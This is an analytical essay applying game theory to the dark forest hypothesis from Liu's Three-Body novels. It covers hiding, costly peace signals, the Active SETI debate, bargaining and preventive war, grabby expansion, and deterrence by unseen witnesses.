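Liu's survival axiom does not by itself make *M* large enough. Ou takes the axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. If its other gains and losses have a maximum size, an *M* just over twice that maximum is enough to represent this preference. But in the example, *M* has to be about 1,600 times *B* + *C*. Somebody may value staying alive above all else and still drive to a concert, because the drive is only slightly dangerous. A civilization can likewise put survival first and accept an extra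 0.063% risk of extinction in exchange for company.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that contact helps a civilization survive. An older species might warn it about a dangerous technology, or help it after a disaster. Let *h* be the amount by which detection lowers the risk of extinction through help of this kind, averaged over everyone who might do the detecting, and let *B* cover only the other benefits. The condition becomes

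(*d*₁ − *d*₀)ρ*M* > (*d*₁ − *d*₀)*hM* + *B* + *C*

*M* now appears on both sides. If *h* is larger than ρ, a bigger *M* makes revealing better, so the argument from enormous stakes favors broadcasting. With ρ at 0.07 and nine in ten detectors peaceful, each peaceful contact would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 7.8 percentage points to justify broadcasting. A civilization that is already fairly safe doesn't have that much risk to lower, but one that expects to destroy itself might. The physicist Adrian Kent makes a similar exception in *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011). He thinks the chance of new habitats and knowledge may not justify even a small risk of extinction, unless a species is already desperate.

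*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026), which turns episodes of Liu's novels into games, gives a stronger result in favor of hiding. In its survival game, Earth and Trisolaris both know that other civilizations may exist, and hiding is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. According to Dam, the game assumes that a civilization which reveals its position invites destruction by the other player or by somebody unknown. In the notation above, that sets *d*₁ and ρ to 1. If hiding is safe, it is then the better choice whenever *M* is larger than *B* + *C*, so *M* need not be enormous. But the result depends on the assumption that exposure is fatal, which a reader who doubts the dark forest will also doubt.

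### Quiet survivors

Civilizations could also end up quiet even if none of them made this calculation. Kent wrote his paper in 2005 and released it in 2011, after *Science* rejected it. He supposes that life is fairly common, that species from different planets sometimes meet, and that these meetings often leave one species extinct or much reduced. Species that advertise their planets have more such meetings, so eventually most survivors are hard to notice. Some may be hiding on purpose. Others may have no interest in sending signals, or may be so unfamiliar in form that nobody recognizes them as alive.

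Kent admits that the most successful species on Earth generally do not hide from their competitors. He thinks planets may be different because they are so far apart. Predators in a forest come across prey sooner or later, but an interstellar predator may never find an inhabited planet unless its inhabitants reveal it.

This can explain the silence only if conspicuous civilizations are destroyed quickly, because new ones keep appearing. Suppose one appears somewhere in the galaxy every million years. If each lasts 1,000 years before something destroys it, the galaxy contains 0.001 of them on average, and an observer will almost certainly see none. If each lasts 10 million years, the galaxy contains about ten at any time.

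Kent also notices that his scenario may undermine itself, because anyone who attacks a conspicuous planet may become conspicuous too. Others can infer from the planet's sudden silence that somebody has moved in. If this danger deters every predator, the noisy species survives. Kent answers that species differ in caution. Some attack anything they notice, some watch for other predators first, and some never get involved. He therefore claims only that selection has made conspicuous species much rarer, and he concedes that even this may be wrong. He thinks nobody could model the process convincingly without knowing how often such species arise and how well they can attack and defend themselves.

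He argues that a species trying to stay hidden may attack a noisy neighbor. It may worry that the noise will attract predators to the area, and decide that destroying the neighbor is less dangerous than leaving it alone. It need not fear the neighbor itself, so proof that the neighbor was peaceful would not help.

### Why a promise of peace proves nothing

In most other cases such proof would help a great deal, and the simplest way to attempt it is to claim to be peaceful. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Suppose 10% of civilizations are hostile, and both hostile and peaceful civilizations always announce peaceful intentions. A listener should still think there is a 10% chance that the sender is hostile. This holds even if the listener understands every word, which Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt.

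Cheap talk fails here because a hostile sender wants to be trusted at least as much as a peaceful one does. But Baliga and Sjöström used a model of an arms race to show that cheap talk can sometimes be useful.

### Signals that a hostile sender would not copy

A listener can learn more from an act if a hostile sender would lose too much by doing it. In a simple model by Ou, peaceful civilizations send a signal and hostile ones do not, as long as a peaceful sender loses no more by signaling than trust is worth and a hostile sender loses at least that much.

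Suppose a civilization gains 5 from being trusted, whether it is peaceful or hostile. A peaceful civilization loses 2 by dismantling its long-range weapons, since it never planned to use them, while a hostile one loses 8, since it did. Only the peaceful one will dismantle them, so dismantling them proves peaceful intent and refusing proves hostility. If the hostile civilization lost only 4, it would dismantle its weapons too, and doing so would prove nothing. The signal would also fail if the hostile civilization gained 10 from being trusted, which is quite plausible, because a trusting victim is easier to destroy.

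Ou suggests irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and sharing technology as possible signals. All of them are difficult between stars. An observer many light-years away would have to see that the weapons were gone and that no others existed. Sharing technology could give the receiver the means to attack. And a signal that only requires vast resources, such as an enormous beacon, is about as hard for a hostile sender to produce as for a peaceful one.

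Some states do not need a rival to signal peaceful intent. The appendix to *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) describes a case where containing a rival would leave a state worse off than even the worst result of accommodating it, so the state accommodates the rival whatever it signals. A civilization whose strikes usually fail is in much the same position, and can hold fire without proof of goodwill as long as it expects peaceful rivals to hold fire too.

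In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states which want only security rarely fight each other, because they can show their motives through conduct that others can watch, such as their treatment of minorities and weaker neighbors. In a later paper, he models reassurance as a costly signal. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov write in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) that the signals in his model work when trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks for peace. Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made large cuts to Soviet forces without waiting for the West to match them.

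A gesture meant to show peaceful intent has to be big enough that an aggressor would refuse to make it, and small enough that the sender survives if the other side takes advantage of it. States can often find a gesture that meets both conditions, but there may be none when a single strike can end a civilization. Two computer programs could in principle read each other's source code to determine what the other would do, but civilizations have no equivalent.

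Being observed also doesn't help a species with a bad record. Kent thinks that an alien who even glanced at Earth would find our intentions "mixed and fickle" at best. If we found a weaker species on a planet rich in resources, he says, our leaders would talk about peace and many of us would mean it, but history suggests that we would colonize the planet in the long run. An observer might not judge humanity to be what Kydd calls a security seeker.

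### When peace messages make a conflict harder to end

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that trying to reassure the other side can also do harm. In their model, an old member of one group meets a young member of another in each period, and the two play a stag hunt. Each group is permanently either normal or bad, and bad groups always fight. The old member's only memory from youth is an impression, sometimes mistaken, of how the other side behaved. Before the two act, the old member can give up some of their payoff to send the young one a private reassuring message.

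If sending the message reduces the sender's payoff too little, bad groups copy it so often that it means nothing, and if it reduces the payoff too much, nobody sends it. Between these extremes, there is an equilibrium in which normal people send it only after a bad memory, and then only some of the time. Bad groups copy it just often enough to leave the listener undecided between peace and fighting. With the payoffs from the first small game (4, 3, 2 and 0), the listener is undecided when it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the sender will hold fire. If half of all groups are bad, bad senders therefore use the message half as often as normal ones.

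Even such a weak signal makes a fight between two normal groups less likely to start. It doesn't shorten a fight that has already started, because private messages leave no evidence for later generations. Such a fight stops only when somebody mistakes an attack for peaceful behavior.

If messages occasionally leak, a leaked success can convince everyone who comes later that peace is possible, making peace permanent in one equilibrium, while in another a leaked failure convinces them that peace is hopeless and they fight forever. Even when a conflict eventually ends, leaked failures can prolong it by making later listeners harder to persuade. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels, unless the public can be counted on to forgive after seeing a single success.

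A radio message to another star is hard to keep private, since the beam continues past its target. Others could learn from a failed attempt at peace that peace does not work. But the groups in this model survive any number of fights, so it fits two feuding peoples much better than civilizations that one strike can destroy.

### The dispute over Active SETI

People have already sent messages to the stars. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to transmit one toward a star cluster in Hercules, and the later "Cosmic Call" messages went to stars 30 to 75 light-years away. Kent records that the astronomer Martin Ryle, a Nobel laureate, protested against the Arecibo message and lobbied the International Astronomical Union to condemn it. The physicist Stephen Hawking later warned that revealing our location to an advanced, militaristic civilization could be catastrophic.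 *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) recommends sending fewer signals and describes a simulation with language models that supports his warning. But some of the simulated civilizations have a militaristic worldview that makes them aggressive toward weaker ones, so the simulation can't show whether real aliens would behave that way.

The best-known supporter of Active SETI is Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, which sends messages meant for other civilizations. He argues that any civilization capable of traveling here could already pick up our radio and television signals, so keeping quiet now would not protect us. Supporters also point out that no search will succeed if every civilization listens without transmitting.

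Brin and other opponents reply that ordinary broadcasts get very faint with distance, while a message aimed at a particular star is far stronger in that direction. Astronomers would have to determine how far away Earth can be detected, but the hiding condition shows why the answer matters. If Earth is already easy to find, *d*₁ − *d*₀ is close to zero, and another message adds hardly any danger but also hardly any chance of discovery, which is supposed to bring the benefits. Supporters would then have to argue that the content of the message matters, for instance because aliens who already know about us are waiting for an invitation.

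Kent argues that a message cannot be defended on the grounds that probably nobody will receive it, because it would then be useless. Anyone who defends sending it has to assume that somebody receives it, and should then ask how likely the recipient is to harm us. The same reasoning raised the required value of contact from 0.063% of *M* to 7%. Kent adds that any such aliens do not seem to have advertised themselves, which he thinks should worry us a little. Their silence is weak evidence, since an empty galaxy would be just as quiet.

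Kent also doubts that a species advanced enough to reach us must have become peaceful. He argues that every living thing has presumably evolved to compete for resources, and that a species that controls a lot of them has probably kept a strong urge to survive and reproduce. He allows that cooperation may turn out to be the better strategy, and says we should hope it does.

Kent argues that aliens might attack Earth even if it has nothing worth the trip, since great empires have often taken small, poor territories because it was easy for them. He jokes that an alien government might not bother to send a fleet, but he can imagine three bored undergraduates attacking as a holiday project with borrowed laboratory equipment. His underlying point is fair, because what matters is how much effort an attack takes, and a very advanced attacker might need very little.

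Broadcasting openly fails as a costly signal of peaceful intentions, though some supporters say it shows that we trust whoever is listening. A strong, hostile species risks much less by revealing its position than a weak, peaceful one does, so the senders that the signal is supposed to exclude can send it most easily. A hostile civilization might even broadcast as a lure, as Hanson suggested. Kent adds that many aggressors in human history did not care whether their victims were peaceful.

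None of this shows that aliens are dangerous. Kent's case depends on requiring us to be sure that the probability of harm is negligible, which nobody can be. The benefits of contact are just as uncertain and could be very large. Apart from those benefits, though, humanity today would lose almost nothing by not transmitting (*C* is close to zero), so the benefits alone have to justify the risk.

Opponents also object that a few people with a transmitter are making this decision for everyone. In 2015, Brin and others signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends more messages. They have good reason to worry about decisions by small groups, even well-meaning ones. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a transmission is safe, and they judge independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one transmits. Kent wants an enforced ban. He also suggests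 that within the next few thousand years we retrieve the Pioneer and Voyager probes, which carry directions to the solar system, but admits that these steps might only be gestures.

*First, Do Nothing* (2020), by Kelly Smith and John Traphagan, advises against replying at first if we detect aliens. There is a strong case for waiting, since we could still reply later and we cannot take back a message once we send it. If the aliens are 50 light-years away, a message and its answer would take 100 years, so ten years of thought would add only a tenth. Waiting is most useful if we can learn something in the meantime, but by listening we would learn mainly about civilizations that are not trying to hide.

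## What scarcity and shifting power add

The conditions for hiding and for striking contain no term for resources, so scarcity, the subject of Liu's second axiom, has so far played no part in the argument. Scarcity would most likely raise the base threat, as *Dark Forest Theory* suggests. Suppose 5% of neighbors are hostile now, and competition raises the chance that a peaceful one turns dangerous from 5% to 30%. The base threat then rises from about 10% to about 34%, and war becomes risk-dominant once strikes succeed 33% of the time, instead of 45%. That would be a large effect, but the 30% is invented. A defender of the axiom still has to explain why neighbors who want the same matter would fight over it instead of dividing it.

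### Why some division is better than a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational states would fight over something they could share. In his example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or either can start a war. War gives each player an even chance of winning the whole $100 and costs each $20. It is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

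The same holds for unequal players. Let *p* now be A's chance of winning, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be the war's costs to A and B, as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs anything, however badly both sides want the prize. A strong side can demand more than a weak one, but it still has no reason to prefer war.

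Scarcity does matter in one way, by making the prize more valuable relative to the cost of war. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and the war still costs each player $20, each cost falls from 20% of the prize to 2%, and the range shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4. The range never closes completely, but when it is this narrow, a small mistake about the other side's strength can ruin the bargain.

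The argument assumes that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles. Fearon compares a leader who does like them to a compulsive gambler. Liu's first axiom makes the assumption more plausible for civilizations than for states, since a species that puts survival above everything should especially dislike risking its existence in a war for more matter. So the first axiom here discourages the kind of war that the second encourages.

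Bargaining also requires a way to make offers, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that aliens would have one. A border may need less language than a treaty, because each side can stop at some line and watch whether the other does the same, although between stars this could take centuries.

### When bargaining fails

Two sides can miss a good bargain because each knows something about its own strength that the other does not. If both players in the $100 example are certain that they would win, each values war at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. They cannot easily correct each other, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a side with a good plan of attack would spoil the plan by revealing it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better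 intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain this to the Russians without giving them time to prepare.

Civilizations that hide, following dark forest reasoning, would have this problem in an extreme form. If a civilization conceals its weapons, a neighbor that has found it has no basis for estimating what those weapons can do.

But learning the truth about a rival does not always prevent war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. He also doubts that ignorance explains long civil wars, since both sides usually know each other well after a few years of fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

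A second obstacle is a prize that can't be divided. Liu's warships come close, because half the supplies a crew needs may be no better than none. Fearon accepts this as a possible cause of war but thinks it is rare, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell argues that it is not a separate cause. Suppose two ships have enough supplies between them for only one crew, and each has an even chance of winning a battle that would destroy a tenth of the supplies. Both crews would do better to draw lots, which gives them the same odds and destroys no supplies. But after the draw, the losing crew still has its weapons and has nothing to lose by using them.

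The crews have a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer some agreement to fighting, but at least one would have a reason to break it later. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning a prize, and each side loses the equivalent of 10% of it by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 60% of the prize to either side, and no division can give both sides that much. An even split would still be better for both than attacking at the same time, which is worth 40% to each, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Repeated interaction does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

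This game is harsher than the stag hunt. Fearon doubts that a stag hunt alone would lead two states to war, because they could talk to each other. Civilizations lack that remedy if they cannot communicate or cannot believe what they hear.

None of these obstacles makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

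### A worked example of preventive war

Commitment problems matter most to the dark forest argument when one side expects to become weaker. Suppose two sides share a stream of resources worth 1 in total. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before, so the current period is worth 1 − δ. The declining side would win a war now with probability *p*, and a war from the next period on with the lower probability *p*′. War reduces the declining side's payoff by *c*₁ and the rising side's by *c*₂.

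If the declining side fights now, it gets

payoff from fighting = *p* − *c*₁

If it waits, the most it can receive in this period is everything, or 1 − δ. From the next period on, the rising side can get 1 − *p*′ − *c*₂ by fighting, so it will not accept less than that, whatever it promised earlier. At most *p*′ + *c*₂ remains for the declining side:

payoff from waiting ≤ (1 − δ) + δ(*p*′ + *c*₂)

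The declining side therefore fights if

*p* − δ*p*′ > (1 − δ) + *c*₁ + δ*c*₂

This is a special case of a general condition in Powell's paper. Peace breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

With *p* = 0.9, δ = 0.95 and both costs at 0.1, the right side is 0.245. If the declining side's chance of winning will drop to 0.2, the left side is 0.71, and the declining side fights. If its chance will drop only to 0.8, the left side is 0.14, and the condition does not predict a war. The threshold is a later chance of winning of about 0.69.

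The condition favors peace because it assumes that the rising side later concedes as much as it would be willing to give up to avoid war. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, *p*′ − *c*₁. The table shows how much this difference matters. Fighting now is worth 0.8 in every row.

| Later chance of winning *p*′ | Waiting, if the rising side gives all it can | Waiting, if the rising side takes all it can |
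|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no decline) | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

A large decline leads to war in both columns, but a small one does so only if the declining side expects the stronger neighbor to be grasping.

Liu's technological explosion is a possible large fall in *p*′. Suppose the neighbor might make a breakthrough before the next period that would cut *p*′ from 0.9 to 0.2, with all else unchanged. The declining side fights only when it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 30% if the neighbor would be generous afterwards, but 1.5% is enough if the neighbor would take all it could. So the technological explosion can justify attacking a neighbor that is peaceful today, but how likely the explosion has to be depends on how the neighbor would later use its strength. The neighbor's intentions therefore still matter, though the explosion seemed to make them irrelevant.

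*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) shows that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose that in the example the declining side's chance of winning falls by 0.1 each period until it reaches 0.2 after seven periods. No single step passes the generous test. But even if the declining side received everything for those seven periods, the rising side could then secure 0.7 of what remains, so waiting would be worth at most 0.51, compared with 0.8 for fighting at once.

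Patience helped distant civilizations keep the peace in Ou's repeated game, but here it makes the problem worse, because a patient side has more to lose from a neighbor's slow rise. If the same decline took 50 periods, a side with δ = 0.95 could in principle accept a deal, because it cares little about what happens so far ahead. With δ = 0.99, waiting would be worth at most 0.58, and no peaceful deal would satisfy it.

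Fearon stresses that a declining state in his model attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects to be attacked later. Liu's hunters fear extermination, but a much stronger neighbor would still avoid some effort and losses by making demands instead of fighting, unless it could destroy the weaker side with almost none. An interstellar weapon might let an advanced civilization do that, and the two sides might be unable to exchange demands. The argument for preventive attack is strongest when both conditions hold.

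A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory often let their rivals gain some too, which he describes as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. This is harder with scientific knowledge than with territory, because a civilization that has made a breakthrough could share it with its neighbor but could not convince the neighbor that it had forgotten it.

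### Scarcity between the stars

Steady growth in energy use would take up a star's whole output sooner than one might expect. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and at 1% growth a year we would use that much in about 3,100 years. In theory, the same growth would take up the output of all the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars about 2,500 years later.

A civilization that spreads in all directions at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, that volume is growing by only 0.3% a year. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a civilization that tries to keep growing at 1% a year will run short while nearly every star in the galaxy is still out of its reach. The shortage comes from the limit on travel speed and has little to do with the total amount of matter in the universe.

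Taking a neighbor's stars would not end such a shortage. Two civilizations 1,000 light-years apart each have roughly 2 million stars within 500 light-years. Until they have settled those, each can find an empty star closer to home than any its neighbor holds. Taking a defended star requires a war as well as the journey, against a defender with the energy of a whole star on the spot, while the attacker has to bring everything with it. Accelerating a kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about as much energy as a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion releases, and an invader that wants to stay also has to slow down.

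A civilization that only wants to destroy its neighbor can send weapons that don't need to slow down when they arrive. This makes destruction easier than conquest, but it yields no resources. The unknown hunter in Liu's novel destroys a star instead of taking it, which makes much more sense if the hunter fears whoever lives there than if it needs the star.

Unclaimed space will eventually run out if civilizations are common and keep expanding. The bargaining argument still applies then, since neighbors who meet can agree on a border. But a star provides both energy and strategic power, so a side that gives one up will be in a weaker position the next time they bargain.

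### Growing or hiding

Growth is hard to hide, because a civilization that uses much of a star's light has to give off waste heat, and one that uses many stars gives off more. Some civilizations might compromise by growing slowly or keeping their settlements small, but they would permanently give up some growth, and that loss could itself become a reason to attack. Powell describes a state that must spend heavily on its army forever to deter a rival. If deterrence takes 30% of its income, it keeps 70%. If it could instead fight a war that destroys 10% of everything, with a 90% chance of winning, it would keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% on average, so attacking looks better. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A civilization that gives up most of its growth to hide from one known neighbor could reason the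 same way. But attacking that neighbor frees it to grow only if it has no one else to hide from.

In 1996, Hanson suspected that aggressive expansion was the best strategy. In 2021, he, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model of a universe in which some civilizations choose it. These "grabby" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they hold, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model's three parameters are how fast these civilizations expand, how often they arise, and how steeply their rate of appearance rises with time.

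Humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if intelligent life takes a series of unlikely steps, most of it should appear far in the future. Expanding civilizations would explain our early arrival, because species like ours can arise only before others have taken all the room. Hanson and his colleagues estimate that such civilizations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, we see none because they expand so fast that their light arrives only a little ahead of them.

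The model leaves little room for a galaxy full of hidden civilizations. If expanders develop from quiet civilizations, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations must start to expand for us to expect that even one other has ever been active in our galaxy. Defenders of the dark forest can answer that hunters keep the fraction that low, but the hunters would have to act early. Suppose a civilization spreads at half the speed of light, and a hunter lives 100 light-years away. When the hunter first sees the expansion begin, the settlers have already traveled 50 light-years and reached some 2,000 stars. If the hunter fires at once, its weapon hits the home world at about the time the settlers arrive at the hunter's own star.

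Hunters therefore have to strike before expansion starts. If a civilization is detectable for 1,000 years before it expands, only a hunter within 500 light-years can notice it and hit it in time. Covering the galaxy would take tens of thousands of hunting posts. To build them all, a civilization would itself have to expand across the galaxy without anybody noticing.

I don't consider the 2021 model established. Its main evidence is the date humans appeared and an apparently empty sky. One objection is that the expanding civilizations should eventually contain most of the observers in the universe, which would make it odd that we are not among them. Still, the model follows Liu's second axiom more closely than Liu's own hunters do, since its civilizations keep growing.

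### Whether an early lead in space would last

The same contest could begin in our own solar system. Some writers on space governance argue that whoever first builds a Dyson swarm around the Sun could gain lasting control of the solar system. Machines would mine asteroids and turn the material into solar collectors, which would power more mining. If the number of collectors doubled every year, a group that started four years before its rival would have 16 times as many. Because sunlight is finite, that lead would become permanent. If both sides grew at the same rate until they had used all the light, the leader would end up with 16/17 of it, or about 94%. The leader might even stop its rival from building any collectors.

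Powell's condition suggests that the slower side, if it believed this, would have a reason to attack while the two were still equal. If its chance of winning a war matches its share of the energy, that chance will fall from 0.5 to 0.06. With the same costs and discount factor as before, the left side of the condition is then about 0.44, well above 0.245.

Rivals could share the sunlight instead, but a side that gives up energy also gives up strength. In Fearon's example of the same problem with territory, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later showed that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly. Powell adds that even a sudden change leads to war only if it is fairly large. If war would destroy 10% of the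 prize, a single concession would have to shift the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Rivals in space could therefore do better by dividing the orbits in many small steps than in one big settlement.

Critics doubt that anyone would get a lead of several years. Machines that can copy themselves in space could presumably do so on Earth too, so every group that had them would hurry to use them and would react while a rival kept doubling. There may also be so much room for growth on Earth that one side wins there before space matters. Building a swarm in secret would also be hard. Supporters reply that thin collectors turned edge-on are hard to see and that asteroid mining would make a good cover story, but the necessary mining, refining and self-copying factories are so far from existing that developing them might take a larger effort than the Apollo program. A shortage of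 some rare material could also slow the doubling.

Having more energy does not guarantee victory either. A rival might have better technology, and a latecomer could build closer to the Sun and shade the leader's collectors. If the critics are right that serious competitors would start within months of each other, the danger is much smaller. With yearly doubling, a three-month lead would leave the slower side with about 46% of the sunlight instead of 50%, a loss far too small to rule out a peaceful deal.

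## Witnesses and attackers nobody has detected

In the games about striking so far, the two rivals have had only each other to fear. But a third civilization that sees one of them strike may decide that the striker is dangerous and destroy it. In the two-player example from *Dark Forest Theory*, a strike succeeds 70% of the time and there is a 50% chance that the rival is peaceful. Under those assumptions, waiting is safer if striking carries more than a 17.5% chance of being destroyed by a witness.

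### The chance of getting away with it

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compares a civilization considering a preventive attack on Earth to the United States just before the first Soviet nuclear bomb. Some American planners wanted a war before the Soviet Union grew too strong, and in 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke one. The paper's title refers to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Korhonen thinks fear of retaliation was a major reason no state has ever launched a preventive nuclear attack.

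An interstellar attacker escapes punishment only if it succeeds in four ways. It has to identify every target that matters, hit the targets hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilization able and willing to attack it afterwards. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no other attacker)

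An attacker that is 95% sure of each has a 0.95⁴ = 81.5% chance of escaping, which leaves an 18.5% chance of punishment. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance of punishment is 34%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require it to be about 99.75% sure of each.

Korhonen doubts that anyone could be so sure. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilizations, they would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapon arrived. A few survivors in distant space habitats could also rebuild. Korhonen calculates that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short respite for a civilization that attacked to make itself permanently safe.

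If advanced species are rare, the other civilizations are probably colonies of the victim or the attacker. The attacker's own colonies would also have reason to worry, because a civilization willing to exterminate aliens may not spare its relatives. Distance doesn't clearly help the attacker. If civilizations are far apart, the victim has centuries to spread out and arm itself, and if they are close together, there are many potential witnesses.

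The 18.5% is only an illustration. It assumes that the four conditions fail independently. If one gap in the attacker's knowledge made all of them fail together, the chance of punishment would be just 5%. The figure also treats every failure as leading to punishment, although Korhonen admits that survivors might be unable to retaliate or prefer not to draw attention to themselves. And the formula leaves out the danger of waiting. If punishment means extinction, an 18.5% risk is worth taking to remove a neighbor with a 40% chance of ever destroying you, but not one with a 5% chance.

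Only the last of the four probabilities concerns witnesses. Suppose each witness independently has a 1% chance of noticing the attack and responding. With five witnesses, the chance that none of them does is about 95%, which is Korhonen's figure. With a hundred, that chance falls to 37%, and the overall chance of punishment rises to 69%.

A witness that responds takes the same risks as the original attacker, including the risk that someone else is watching. Korhonen replies that attacking a proven aggressor is different from attacking a stranger, because the aggressor has shown that it is willing to strike and what it can do. But seeing what the aggressor can do may frighten the witness into staying quiet. Each witness would also prefer that someone else took the risk. *Counterterrorism*, a game-theoretic article about governments facing terrorists, describes a similar problem. A government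 that goes after terrorists protects all their potential targets, while one that improves its own defenses keeps much of the benefit, so governments tend to defend too much and attack too little. Civilizations that behaved the same way would often hide and seldom punish attackers.

### Hiding without striking

A civilization that worries about witnesses to an attack can still accept the dark forest argument for hiding. Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, revises Liu's rule to "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks" and drops the attack. In passages that Dam quotes, Yu reasons that a more advanced civilization might see any attack. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may draw stronger hunters who come looking for the shooter. Yu therefore advises a civilization that discovers another to reduce contact with the outside world instead of eliminating or even observing the other.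 Giving up observation seems excessive, since a telescope only receives light, though a probe sent for a closer look could reveal its sender.

Yu's argument gets stronger as the forest gets more dangerous. If hunters destroy everyone they notice, a visible strike is as deadly to the attacker as a broadcast would be. The same assumption that favors hiding therefore also discourages striking, unless nobody can see where the strike came from. The rule works best for a civilization that has found a neighbor and has not itself been noticed. If the neighbor already knows where it is, hiding no longer protects it from that neighbor.

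Jebari and Asker infer from one nearby civilization that many others exist and that something restrains them. They argue for restraint on this basis, without assuming that anyone would punish an attack.

The first part of the inference is strong. Suppose the galaxy is either crowded or almost empty, and the chance of a detectable civilization within 100 light-years of us is 50% if it is crowded and 1 in 10,000 if it is almost empty. Someone who thought a crowded galaxy only 1% likely should raise that to 98% after finding such a neighbor. The main exception is a neighbor related to us, for instance because life once traveled between the two stars. Finding one would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the galaxy.

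It is harder to establish that something restrains these civilizations. Humanity's survival is weak evidence, because a civilization more than about 50 light-years away has not had time to detect our first radio signals and strike us. Also, if someone had destroyed humanity, we would not be here to observe it. The neighbor's survival is better evidence, but its strength depends on how long the neighbor has been visible. If hunters destroy 10% of visible civilizations each century, a civilization has a 90% chance of surviving 100 years of visibility, a 35% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and a 0.5% chance of surviving 5,000. A neighbor that began using radio a century ago would therefore be very weak evidence against such hunters.

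Jebari and Asker also leave open what stops civilizations from attacking, and this affects what humanity should do. If they refrain because they fear witnesses, the same fear should restrain both us and our neighbor, but if they refrain only because they haven't found each other, the restraint ends on discovery. Jebari and Asker conclude that both parties would avoid the trap if each assumed the other was unlikely to attack. That was already true of the stag hunt. Their argument adds a reason to make the assumption, but it works only if the neighbor reasons the same way.

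### When nobody knows who else is there

Korhonen and Yu assume that an unseen civilization would punish an attacker, but it might help the attacker or attack whoever stayed peaceful. In his 2026 preprint, Dam asks how far a civilization that assumes nothing about the others can trust an answer based only on the rival it has located. He calls the list of players an *open roster* when no player knows that its own list is complete.

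A civilization V has located U and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. V wants to exist for as many time steps as possible out of the present one and *n* later ones. In Dam's main example, V knows that U will attack it in every later step. V has a 90% chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Each of V's strikes has a 90% chance of destroying U, and each of U's attacks has a 99% chance of destroying V.

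With two later steps, there are three steps in all. V certainly exists at the start of the first and has a 0.9 chance of existing at the start of the second. If V does nothing, U attacks, and V's chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.008. If V strikes at once, U survives to attack only a tenth of the time, and V's chance of reaching the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.73. V can therefore expect 1.91 steps if it does nothing and 2.63 if it strikes. The difference, *m*, is 0.72.

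Now suppose an unseen civilization destroys U before U can attack, then protects V if V held fire and attacks V if V struck. In the extreme case, V can expect nearly 2.8 steps if it holds fire and about 1.9 if it strikes. Unseen players can favor holding fire by at most *a*(*n* − 1), where *a* is V's 90% chance of getting through a quiet step. Here that is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

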